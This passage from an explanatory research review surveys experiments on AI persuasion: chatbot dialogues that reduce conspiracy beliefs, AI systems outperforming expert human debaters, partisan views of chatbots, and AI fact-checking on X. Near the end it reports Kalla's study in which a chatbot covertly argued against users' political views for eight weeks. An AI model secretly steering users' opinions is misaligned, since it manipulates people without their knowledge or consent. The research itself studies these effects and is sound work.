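| AI's advice | First estimate of "over 21" | Revised estimate | Bayes' rule |
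|---|---|---|---|
| Over 21 | 2.5% | 32% | 7% |
| Over 21 | about 45% | about 53% | 69% |
| Under 21 | 98% | 78% | 91% |

Participants kept their first estimate 79% of the time. With the AI's advice, their accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, although the AI alone was right 76% of the time. Telling some participants how accurate the AI was made little difference. People who were unsure changed their estimates too little, while people who were nearly certain changed theirs a lot when the AI contradicted them. Perhaps those who were nearly certain realised they had been overconfident, since a typical first estimate took only four seconds.

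People also give too little weight to advice from other people. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which participants received identical advice, supposedly from either a human or an AI, and found similar responses to both. So people can give too little weight to a well-informed machine's advice without wanting to reject its answer or particularly disliking machines.

### The first conspiracy dialogues

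*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) examines a much harder case, belief in conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. Many psychologists thought evidence could hardly change such beliefs. The researchers asked 2,190 American believers to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. The model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

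Participants then had an AI dialogue, a written conversation in which a language model responds to the reasons a person gives for a belief. The dialogue lasted three rounds and took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

The dialogues reduced belief by about 20%. Across two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

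These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that believers ignore evidence because they want to believe. But the change could have come from the facts participants received, their knowledge that the source was an AI, the politeness of the conversation, or having just written down their own case.

### Removing one feature at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the explanations in two further experiments with 2,193 American adults, changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. The table shows the first experiment, which used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants.

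| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI writes replies half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants rate their belief before listing their evidence | 10.3 |
| The rated statement leaves out participants' evidence | 13.3 |
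| The AI uses no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed reliably from the standard one. In that version the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it might ask someone who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks to think about the victims. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

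This is good evidence that the AI changed people's minds mainly through its arguments. However, when told to avoid facts, the AI made other appeals instead, such as asking people to think of the victims. Some participants may have resented this, which would make facts seem more important than they were. Across individual conversations, belief fell further when the AI used more evidence and cited more sources, but not when it was friendlier or told more stories. Participants who changed their minds also mostly credited the facts, though people do not always know what persuaded them.

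The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and had 903 participants. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue, 11.8 points after a single message that answered the participant's reasons, and 1.4 points after a conversation about something else. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Patient conversation may therefore help a little, but most of the effect does not depend on it.

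The first experiment could reliably detect a loss only if a change removed about 6 or 7 of the 10.9 points. For instance, when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, the estimated loss was 1.8 points, but the true effect could have been anything from a loss of 6.1 to a gain of 2.5. The results therefore show that the AI can change people's minds without appearing neutral, but not that appearing neutral has no effect.

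### Which believers resist

If people reject evidence to protect their identity, the dialogues should work less well on beliefs that matter to them and that their friends share. In 2024, Costello and colleagues found a smaller effect on more important beliefs. Among people who rated a theory as extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 points more than in the control group. In the 2026 study, belief fell by 9.8 points for very important beliefs and 14.7 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Both results are in the direction the identity view predicts. But people who consider a theory important have probably read more about it, so there may have been more evidence to rebut.

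Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how many people close to them agreed with the theory, which allows a more direct test of Kahan's argument. The best estimate is that the dialogue reduced belief by 6.5 points less when everyone close to a participant agreed than when no one did. But the plausible range runs from 19 points less to 6 points more, so the result is inconclusive. Costello and colleagues calculate that the data are about seven times more likely if there is no relationship than if there is one, though this figure depends on how strong a relationship they considered likely beforehand. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, belief still fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group.

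The effect was 4.5 points smaller for Republicans than for Democrats, but this difference too could be due to chance. Trust in AI had a clearer influence. In three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale increased the effect by about 2 points. Even people with fairly low trust moved by almost 11 points, so the dialogues do not depend on unusually high trust in AI.

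In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested beliefs much more closely tied to religious, ethnic and political identity. In January 2025, they recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one conspiracy theory about Jews, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families control world events. Some discussed their belief with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some discussed working from home with it, and some read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

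The dialogue reduced belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation, about as much as in the earlier studies. It also reduced belief by 9.3 points more than the warning. The comparison with the warning matters because participants may lower their ratings just to please the researchers. People who read the warning also knew which answer the researchers wanted, yet their ratings fell much less. The comparison is imperfect because someone who has just read several good arguments may feel more pressure to concede.

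The dialogue worked somewhat less well on the most antisemitic participants. Either group identity or stronger prior belief could explain this. Participants also gave very different reasons for their beliefs. Among those who believed that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person. No leaflet could answer so many different claims, which may be why an AI that answers each person separately works better than standard corrections.

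### Whether the speaker seems human

Researchers can test the neutral-source explanation more directly by keeping the AI the same and changing who people think they are talking to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though all of them were talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims by about 5, whichever they were told.

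Not everyone who was told they were talking to an expert believed it was a human. In later comments, 45% of this group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues found no difference between the two groups when they left out the people who suspected an AI, but leaving them out could have made the groups less comparable.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate deception. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who disliked COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Some expected to talk to an AI, while others expected a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the replies, and those from the supposed humans had artificial delays and occasional spelling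 mistakes.

Compared with an unrelated conversation, belief fell by 7.9 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a human. The researchers had predicted a larger drop for the supposed AI. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide.

The measured gap may be too large, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Such people may be harder to persuade in general, and the researchers did not remove similar people from the AI group. The model also wrote in a blunt, human style under both labels, which may have seemed odd from a machine. Still, neither experiment supports the idea that people accept evidence because a machine delivers it. On a sensitive health topic, the AI label may even have made the arguments less persuasive.

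### Climate and vaccines

Most conspiracy studies compare a dialogue with an irrelevant conversation, which shows that the dialogue works but not that it works better than a good leaflet. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, made that harder comparison with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not received the HPV vaccine, or who were unsure whether their children had.

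In March and April 2025, some parents talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers had given the model each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Other parents read their government's ordinary health information, and a control group read nothing. The government material raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, and the standard chatbot raised it by 0.48. A more conversational version that wrote at most three sentences at a time raised it by 0.33. After 45 days, the government material still had a modest effect, but neither chatbot did. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported vaccinating their child.

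More parents dropped out during the chatbot conversations than while reading, which makes the comparison less certain. But the result is not surprising if evidence is what persuades people. Parents tend to have the same few worries about a vaccine, and health agencies have had years to write good answers to them. An AI has a greater advantage when people's reasons are unusual and nobody has prepared an answer.

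*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments in which conversations with ChatGPT made people less sceptical about climate change. About 36% of the effect remained after a month in one experiment, but it had disappeared after two weeks in the other.

Remshard and colleagues studied 1,201 Americans who were already worried about the climate but often misjudged which actions reduce emissions most. People who talked to a model that the researchers had supplied with climate facts ranked these actions more accurately than people who used an ordinary chatbot, but not reliably more accurately than people who searched the web. Talking to the model also increased people's intentions to take effective action by about 0.2 standard deviations more than searching the web did. None of the participants had to give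 up a belief tied to their group identity, so the study tested how useful AI is as a source of information, not whether it can overcome resistance.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

In the experiments with labels, an AI wrote even the arguments attributed to humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well people persuade with their own arguments. Participants rated their agreement with a policy for Britain, exchanged written messages with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. The AI systems included GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed participants' agreement compared with a conversation about a non-political topic.

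| Persuader | Shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI with human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, had paid time for research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the human persuaders reliably did better than the AI's average.

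The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The kinds of persuader that made more claims were more persuasive, though the claims did not have to be accurate.

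Limiting the AI to human speed reduced its effect by about 30%. This is compatible with the 2026 conspiracy study, where halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably reduce their effect. The shorter replies still came to almost 600 words and 18 claims per conversation, and the study was too small to detect a reduction of about 30%.

People also accepted arguments they had reason to dislike. Among those who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

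The experiment compared an AI with skilled humans only in written conversations between strangers, the setting that suits the AI best. Canvassers usually work face to face, and a friend or family doctor may persuade people in ways that a stranger's messages cannot.

### What this means for the identity view

These dialogues worked, so the version of the identity view in which wanting to believe something makes people immune to evidence is wrong, at least for most participants. A weaker motive is much harder to rule out. In the second 2026 conspiracy experiment, average belief fell from 80.5% to 65.9% after the standard dialogue. If we treat these averages as one person's probabilities, that person gave the AI's case a likelihood ratio of about 0.47. If they also wanted to keep the theory, with the motive factor of 1.2 estimated earlier from Thaler's experiment, their belief would have fallen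 to about 62% without that wish. The motive would have reduced the AI's effect by only four points, too few for these experiments to detect reliably when they compare different kinds of believers.

A defender of the identity view could also ask why belief fell only to 66%. The evidence against many conspiracy theories is very strong. If it were a hundred times more probable when the theory is false than when it is true, belief should have fallen from 80.5% to 4%. But distrust of the AI could explain the smaller drop as well as identity could. Someone who thinks there is a 46% chance that an AI could argue equally well against a true theory should still hold the belief at about 66%. That worry is reasonable, because language models can also argue for falsehoods. The clear influence of trust in AI gives this explanation some support.

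Kahan's model covers only beliefs that mark a person as a member of a group, which many conspiracy theories do not. Ballot and colleagues point out that the most common topic in the 2024 study, at 15% of conversations, was the assassination of President Kennedy more than sixty years earlier. Few people would lose friends by changing their minds about the assassination. But this does not explain every result in the study. Belief that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election, which is closely associated with Donald Trump's supporters, fell 10.6 points more than in the control group. The antisemitic theories are also hard to dismiss as trivial.

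Another reply is that people can change a survey answer without consequence. Nobody the participant knows will find out that they moved a slider from 80 to 66. In 2024, participants also said they would be more willing to ignore or argue with people who shared their old belief, but these were still only survey answers, and their intentions to join protests did not clearly change. Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour that cost participants money, by letting them give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. So an AI can influence more than survey answers, although giving to a children's charity does not threaten anyone's place in a group.

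The privacy of the dialogues also creates a problem for Kahan's account. The sincere believers he describes should resist the evidence even when they are alone. If they readily change their minds in private but keep quiet among friends, the group controls what they say more than what they believe. The experiments recorded what people told researchers but not what they later told their friends.

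## What happens when the machine is seen as partisan or as a rival?

Most of the AI dialogues described so far took place before Americans had firm opinions about the politics of chatbots. Politicians in both parties now accuse AI systems of favouring the other side, so people may start to distrust evidence from a machine the way they distrust evidence from a scientist.

### How AI became a party issue

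In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral (Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025)). "Woke" is a mostly hostile word for progressive views on issues such as race and gender. One of the order's examples of woke AI is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in the pictures it generated. On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused the makers of nearly every major AI model of building progressive and secular views into the models' answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026).

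Complaints from the left are mostly about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk and xAI promote it as the only major model that is not woke (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). In July 2025 letters to AI companies, published by his office, Democratic senator Ed Markey quoted a statement by Grok that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. That is weak evidence, because a language model can't observe its own training and may invent an answer. In October 2026, senior House Democrats demanded that Trump preserve his chatbot conversations. They were investigating whether Grok had influenced White House policy (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*).

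Republican politicians complain more than Democratic ones about biased AI answers, but Republican voters view AI companies more favorably than Democratic voters do. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties' supporters rated AI companies about equally in 2024, and that Democrats' ratings have since fallen sharply while Republicans' have improved. Many people in both parties distrust what AI says about politics. In Verasight's March 2026 survey, *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide how to vote.

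### Whether people are right to see a slant

People see a left-wing slant in models' answers even when they don't know which company made the model, so they can't be reacting to the company's reputation. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the most neutral. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the slant people saw, especially among Republicans.

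Tests of newer models also found political leanings. In October 2026, the research group Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 American elections, three times each, and told them not to avoid the question. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model chose Democrats 97% of the time. These percentages leave out refusals. The Taiwanese news article *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol refused 313 of 1,437 times and Grok 4.7 refused 375 times. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question.

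So a Republican has some reason to expect ChatGPT to lean left. But a model that picks Democrats when forced to choose may still be accurate about trade deficits, and most topics in the study of anonymous answers involved conflicts of values that facts can't settle. It is much less clear how far someone should discount a model's factual claim because of its slant on other questions.

### Warning people that the AI is against their party

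DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how much the accusation of bias matters. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject:

- The government should balance its budget in hard times, as a household must.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
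- Each job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

Each participant discussed one of their beliefs with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The researchers had told the model to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Others also read about the politics of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each side also saw a real photograph of Altman with a politician from the opposing party.

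| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| The training data favour the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus Altman's political links | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced the shift by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. The share of participants who abandoned the misconception altogether fell from 34% to 22%. A fourth group read a milder caution that AI systems can be biased but companies try to correct this. This caution made almost no difference.

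The true loss may be larger than 28%. People could take part only if they agreed at least moderately with a misconception, so some would probably have given a lower answer the second time without any conversation. If that accounts for 0.3 of the 1.20 points, the conversation caused the other 0.9, and the stronger warning removed 0.34 of that 0.9, or 38%. The experiment had no group that skipped the economic conversation, so we can't tell how large this correction should be.

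The warnings worked on both parties. Republicans who had read nothing were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, but the difference in the warning's effect between the parties could have been due to chance. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no reliable difference between strong and weak party supporters, or between people who disliked the other party more and those who disliked it less. Kahan's account would predict a larger effect among people with more loyalty to protect. These comparisons used much smaller groups, though, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

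### Motive or reasonable distrust

People who had read the stronger warning wrote more during the conversation and argued more. To measure how much they argued, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model, GPT-5 mini, compare pairs of conversations and pick the more argumentative participant. If people had used the warning as an excuse to stop thinking, they should have written less, so the researchers consider motivated reasoning the best explanation. In their view, the warning reminded people of their party, and they defended themselves against an opponent, much as Taber and Lodge's students attacked arguments they disliked.

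But a juror who learns that a witness is a friend of the defendant will also look for flaws in the testimony. Kelly's defence of examining unwelcome studies more closely applies here if the objections are good. The AI judge rated only how much people argued, so its ratings don't show whether their objections were good.

It takes very little suspicion to produce an effect this large, so its size doesn't settle the question either. Suppose someone is 75% confident that rent control works. They think an honest AI would have a 90% chance of arguing against it if it doesn't work and a 30% chance if it does. After hearing the AI argue against it, their confidence should fall to 50%. Now suppose a warning convinces them there is a 16% chance that the AI is biased, meaning it would have a 90% chance of arguing against rent control whether or not it works. Their confidence should then fall only to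 57%, so the warning reduces the shift by 28%. Someone who has just read about Altman's donations could easily be that suspicious, even with no wish to keep believing in rent control.

Republicans who support rent control are a more informative case. They were warned that ChatGPT leaned left, but it then argued against a policy that is more popular on the left. An argument against a source's own side should be more convincing, as in the earlier example of a Republican politician who accepts climate science. Yet the warnings still reduced persuasion when people held a misconception that did not fit their party's position. So participants don't seem to have carefully adjusted for the direction of the bias. Perhaps they disliked taking advice from an opponent or concluded that the AI was unreliable. Many people may also not know which side an economist's argument favours.

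A better test would add a group who read that the AI favours their own party. If people are discounting a biased source, this warning should make them more sceptical when the AI's answer suits their party. If they are protecting their party, it should make them less sceptical. Economists who did not know which warning a participant had read could also rate the objections. If the warned participants raised more objections but worse ones, that would suggest they were protecting their party.

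### Fact-checkers with a political slant

Chatbots with an obvious slant can still persuade people on the other side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans, using a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker built from the same model, GPT-5.1. The researchers told each chatbot to reflect its side's principles and limited its web searches mainly to outlets on that side. Participants saw examples of these outlets beforehand, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one, and most participants recognised the slant.

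Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and then rated their trust in it again. Participants in the first experiment used both chatbots, while those in the second chose one of the two.

| Headline and the chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
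| False headline, called false | -0.78 | -0.85 |
| True headline, called false | -0.96 | -1.02 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly judged a true headline, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot judged correctly. Both chatbots were right at least 80% of the time, partly because He and colleagues had told them to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. The researchers did not assign the chatbots' errors at random, so these may have involved confusing headlines, on which people were easier to sway.

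The chatbot's politics made no detectable difference to how much people lowered their trust in false headlines. But when a true headline favoured the other party, people's trust in it rose less if they saw the chatbot as far from their own views than if they saw it as closer to the middle. For example, a conservative would be harder to convince of a true story that helped Democrats if the chatbot confirming it seemed very liberal rather than moderate. This distrust could be sensible, since a very liberal chatbot might confirm such a story even if it were false.

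These results look more encouraging than DiGiuseppe and Robison's, but part of the difference is in how the researchers describe them. He and colleagues call the overall advantage of a like-minded chatbot on true headlines negligible, though it was about 0.2 standard deviations if the ratings roughly follow a bell curve. DiGiuseppe and Robison call the 0.22 effect of their stronger warning meaningful. In both studies, people moved towards a source they thought was on the other side, but not quite as far as they otherwise would have.

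The task may explain why no such effect appeared for false headlines. Participants were judging news they had little reason to care about, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were defending opinions they already held. The chatbots in He and colleagues' study also listed their sources, so people could judge the slant for themselves, whereas a warning about training data suggests a bias that nobody can check.

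### Which machine people choose to ask

When He and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. On the social network X, users can ask Grok or Perplexity, an AI search service, to check a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed about 1.67 million such requests in English between February and September 2025 and found a similar split. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

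Republicans can get unwelcome answers from either Grok or Perplexity, since both were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. When both checked the same post, they agreed 53% of the time, and one called it true and the other false in only 14% of cases. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a later version of the study in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other only slightly more often, on 59.3%.

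Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A machine's public association with one party can therefore affect how people receive its answers, and a less political brand may avoid this problem.

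Republicans may still find a machine easier to believe than a human fact-checker. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) found that AI fact-checks could do more than traditional ones to stop Republicans from sharing false claims made by other Republicans. If Republicans see Grok as friendly, it could have the same advantage as a messenger from their own side, but this depends on it continuing to contradict them when they are wrong.

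### Warnings that mention no party

A warning about AI makes people harder to persuade even when it has nothing to do with their party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a short warning that AI models sound confident but may be inaccurate, and that someone can prompt them to "persuade or manipulate" by presenting one side of an issue. All participants then talked to a model that argued for a political position, usually one opposed to their own. They discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second.

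The warnings reduced the change in people's views by an estimated 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 59%. This figure depends heavily on how the results are averaged. People without a warning moved by about 8 points out of 100, and the warnings reduced this by about 2 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no further difference.

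Orchinik and Rand's warning worked, but the milder caution in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment did not. The caution described possible flaws in a system that companies were trying to make fair, whereas the warning raised the possibility that someone was using the AI to manipulate the reader. People seem to respond more to suspected bad intentions than to news that a machine is imperfect. This also strengthens the case that distrust explains DiGiuseppe and Robison's result, because suspicion of manipulation can reduce persuasion without any threat to a party.

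Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiment seems to conflict with this, since telling people that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect on how far they gave up a conspiracy theory. But the experiment could not rule out that the warning had reduced the change in belief by up to 56%, and its topics were different. Facts can refute a conspiracy theory, but they can't settle whether a country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties, one of the statements in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment. People have more reason to discount a one-sided case when they can't check it against facts.

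Orchinik and Rand present the warning as protection, while DiGiuseppe and Robison treat the loss of persuasion as a drawback. The AI in Orchinik and Rand's study argued for an arbitrary side of a political question, whereas the AI in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study corrected errors. A warning that weakens both kinds of argument equally makes people more stubborn but no better at judging what they are told. Encouragingly, Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but they did not test whether warned participants would still accept a well-supported correction.

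### When the machine competes with the expert

An AI can threaten a specialist's professional identity. A radiologist has spent years learning to find tumours in scans, and a program that also finds them may make that skill less valuable. If the radiologist discounts the program's advice to protect their professional standing, that is identity protection in the sense used here, applied to a profession rather than a political party. But they could also ignore the advice because they doubt its accuracy or fear being sued.

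Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a shadow on a scan is a tumour. The program flags 90% of tumours and 20% of harmless shadows, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and should raise the estimate to 53%. If the radiologist goes only to 30%, they have treated the flag as if its ratio were about 1.7. Wounded pride may be the reason, but it could equally be a justified belief that the program does worse on this hospital's patients than on those its developers tested, or that it has made the same mistake the radiologist would have made. Kovach and colleagues found that ordinary people also give too little weight to advice from both humans and machines when no professional standing is involved.

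Worry about liability is likely to affect what the radiologist does more than what they believe. They might accept the 53% and still avoid a risky procedure, because a court could blame them for following a machine. They might also order a biopsy they consider unnecessary, to protect themselves if they are sued for ignoring the machine. An experimenter should therefore ask radiologists for the probability of a tumour separately from their decision, and randomly vary who would be legally responsible for a mistake.

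An experimenter could test whether radiologists discount a program's advice because they doubt its accuracy or because it threatens their standing. The experimenter would give them the same advice, with the same record of successes and errors, and say that it came from either a program or a colleague. Some radiologists would also learn, truthfully, that the program is more accurate than most specialists. Anyone who only wants the right diagnosis should then give the program's advice more weight. If the radiologists who learned this gave it less weight, threatened standing would be a much better explanation than doubt. The experimenter could then repeat the comparison on a task that radiologists don't regard as part of their skill, such as estimating waiting times for appointments, where the threat should be smaller.

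The judges set aside their politics when interpreting laws, so specialists might be better than the public at judging a machine's advice within their own field. The parapsychology researchers, many of whom had careers at stake, give reason to doubt this. They are probably the closer comparison when an AI competes with specialists, because the AI also threatens the specialists' careers.

### Whether politics will erode the machine's advantage

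If the losses in these experiments carried over to the best persuaders, the AI's lead over people could disappear. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment moved opinions by about 13 to 14 points, compared with 9.7 for the coached debaters. A loss of 28% would leave the AI at about 9.4 to 10 points. But a similar warning about a debater's politics might weaken the debater just as much. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same warning, with the same evidence of bias, about human and AI persuaders who make the same arguments. If both lost a quarter of their effect, the AI would keep its relative advantage.

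A single warning just before a conversation is also a poor match for real politics, in which people hear accusations and denials for years and use the machines themselves. Someone who has had a hundred useful answers from a chatbot may ignore a senator who calls it biased, while someone who already distrusts it may never ask it anything. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the stronger warning reduced people's willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions by 0.2 standard deviations. Over time, this reluctance could matter more than the warning's dampening of each conversation's effect.

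Researchers could detect politicisation by repeating the same dialogue every year with new participants, using both a fixed older model and the current one. They would record how biased people think each model is and how much it changes their views. If Republicans and Democrats both came to see the older model as more partisan, and it persuaded them less even though its arguments stayed the same, politicisation would be the likely cause. Researchers should also track who declines to take part, since those people may distrust AI the most.

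The companies' choices will matter as well. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that ChatGPT's answers already lean slightly towards a user's party when its memory is on. Party supporters may also settle on different machines. Records from X could show whether Republicans still mostly ask Grok and Democrats Perplexity, and whether the two machines contradict each other more often than in 2025, when they did so in 14% of cases.

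## Do these changes of mind last, and do they favour the truth?

An AI dialogue does someone lasting good only if the new belief persists after the conversation and is more accurate than the old one. Most of the experiments described so far measured beliefs within minutes, among paid participants. Outside experiments, people choose whether to discuss their beliefs with a machine, and the machine may produce arguments for a false claim.

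### How long the changes last

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. 76,977 British adults took part, and 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on participants' views remained.

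In the original conspiracy dialogues, by contrast, belief in the theories had not risen again at all after two months. Rabb and colleagues also describe the effect on antisemitic conspiracy beliefs as durable. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of belief, but one likely reason for the difference is that many conspiracy theories depend on a few factual claims. Someone who learns why one of those claims is false still has that reason a month later. An opinion about a tax depends on many considerations, so a person may forget most of the AI's arguments while hearing new ones from the other side.

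The effect of the conspiracy dialogues may also have lasted because they addressed each person's own evidence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's explanations of their opinions, or other personal information, it never added more than one point to the immediate effect. It may still have helped the change last, but they did not test this. The type of belief can't be the whole explanation either, because the causes of climate change are also a matter of fact, yet the effect in one of the earlier climate experiments had disappeared after two weeks.

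Changes in political opinion do not seem to fade at a constant rate. If 40% of a change survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months. In their later experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The models and issues differed, but the comparison suggests people lose most of the change quickly and keep a small part for much longer. The AI's effect on charitable giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

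The AI in those experiments wrote long messages very fast, so people may have agreed because they had no time to think of objections. If so, their agreement should fade faster than agreement with a slower human, but only 5% of the human persuaders' effect lasted. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) similarly reports that chatbots were about as persuasive as humans, immediately and five weeks later.

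### People who never ask to be challenged

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment on more ordinary chatbot use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

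Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a policy question with two possible answers, covert argument produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. The open conversation came last, so its effect had less time to fade, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

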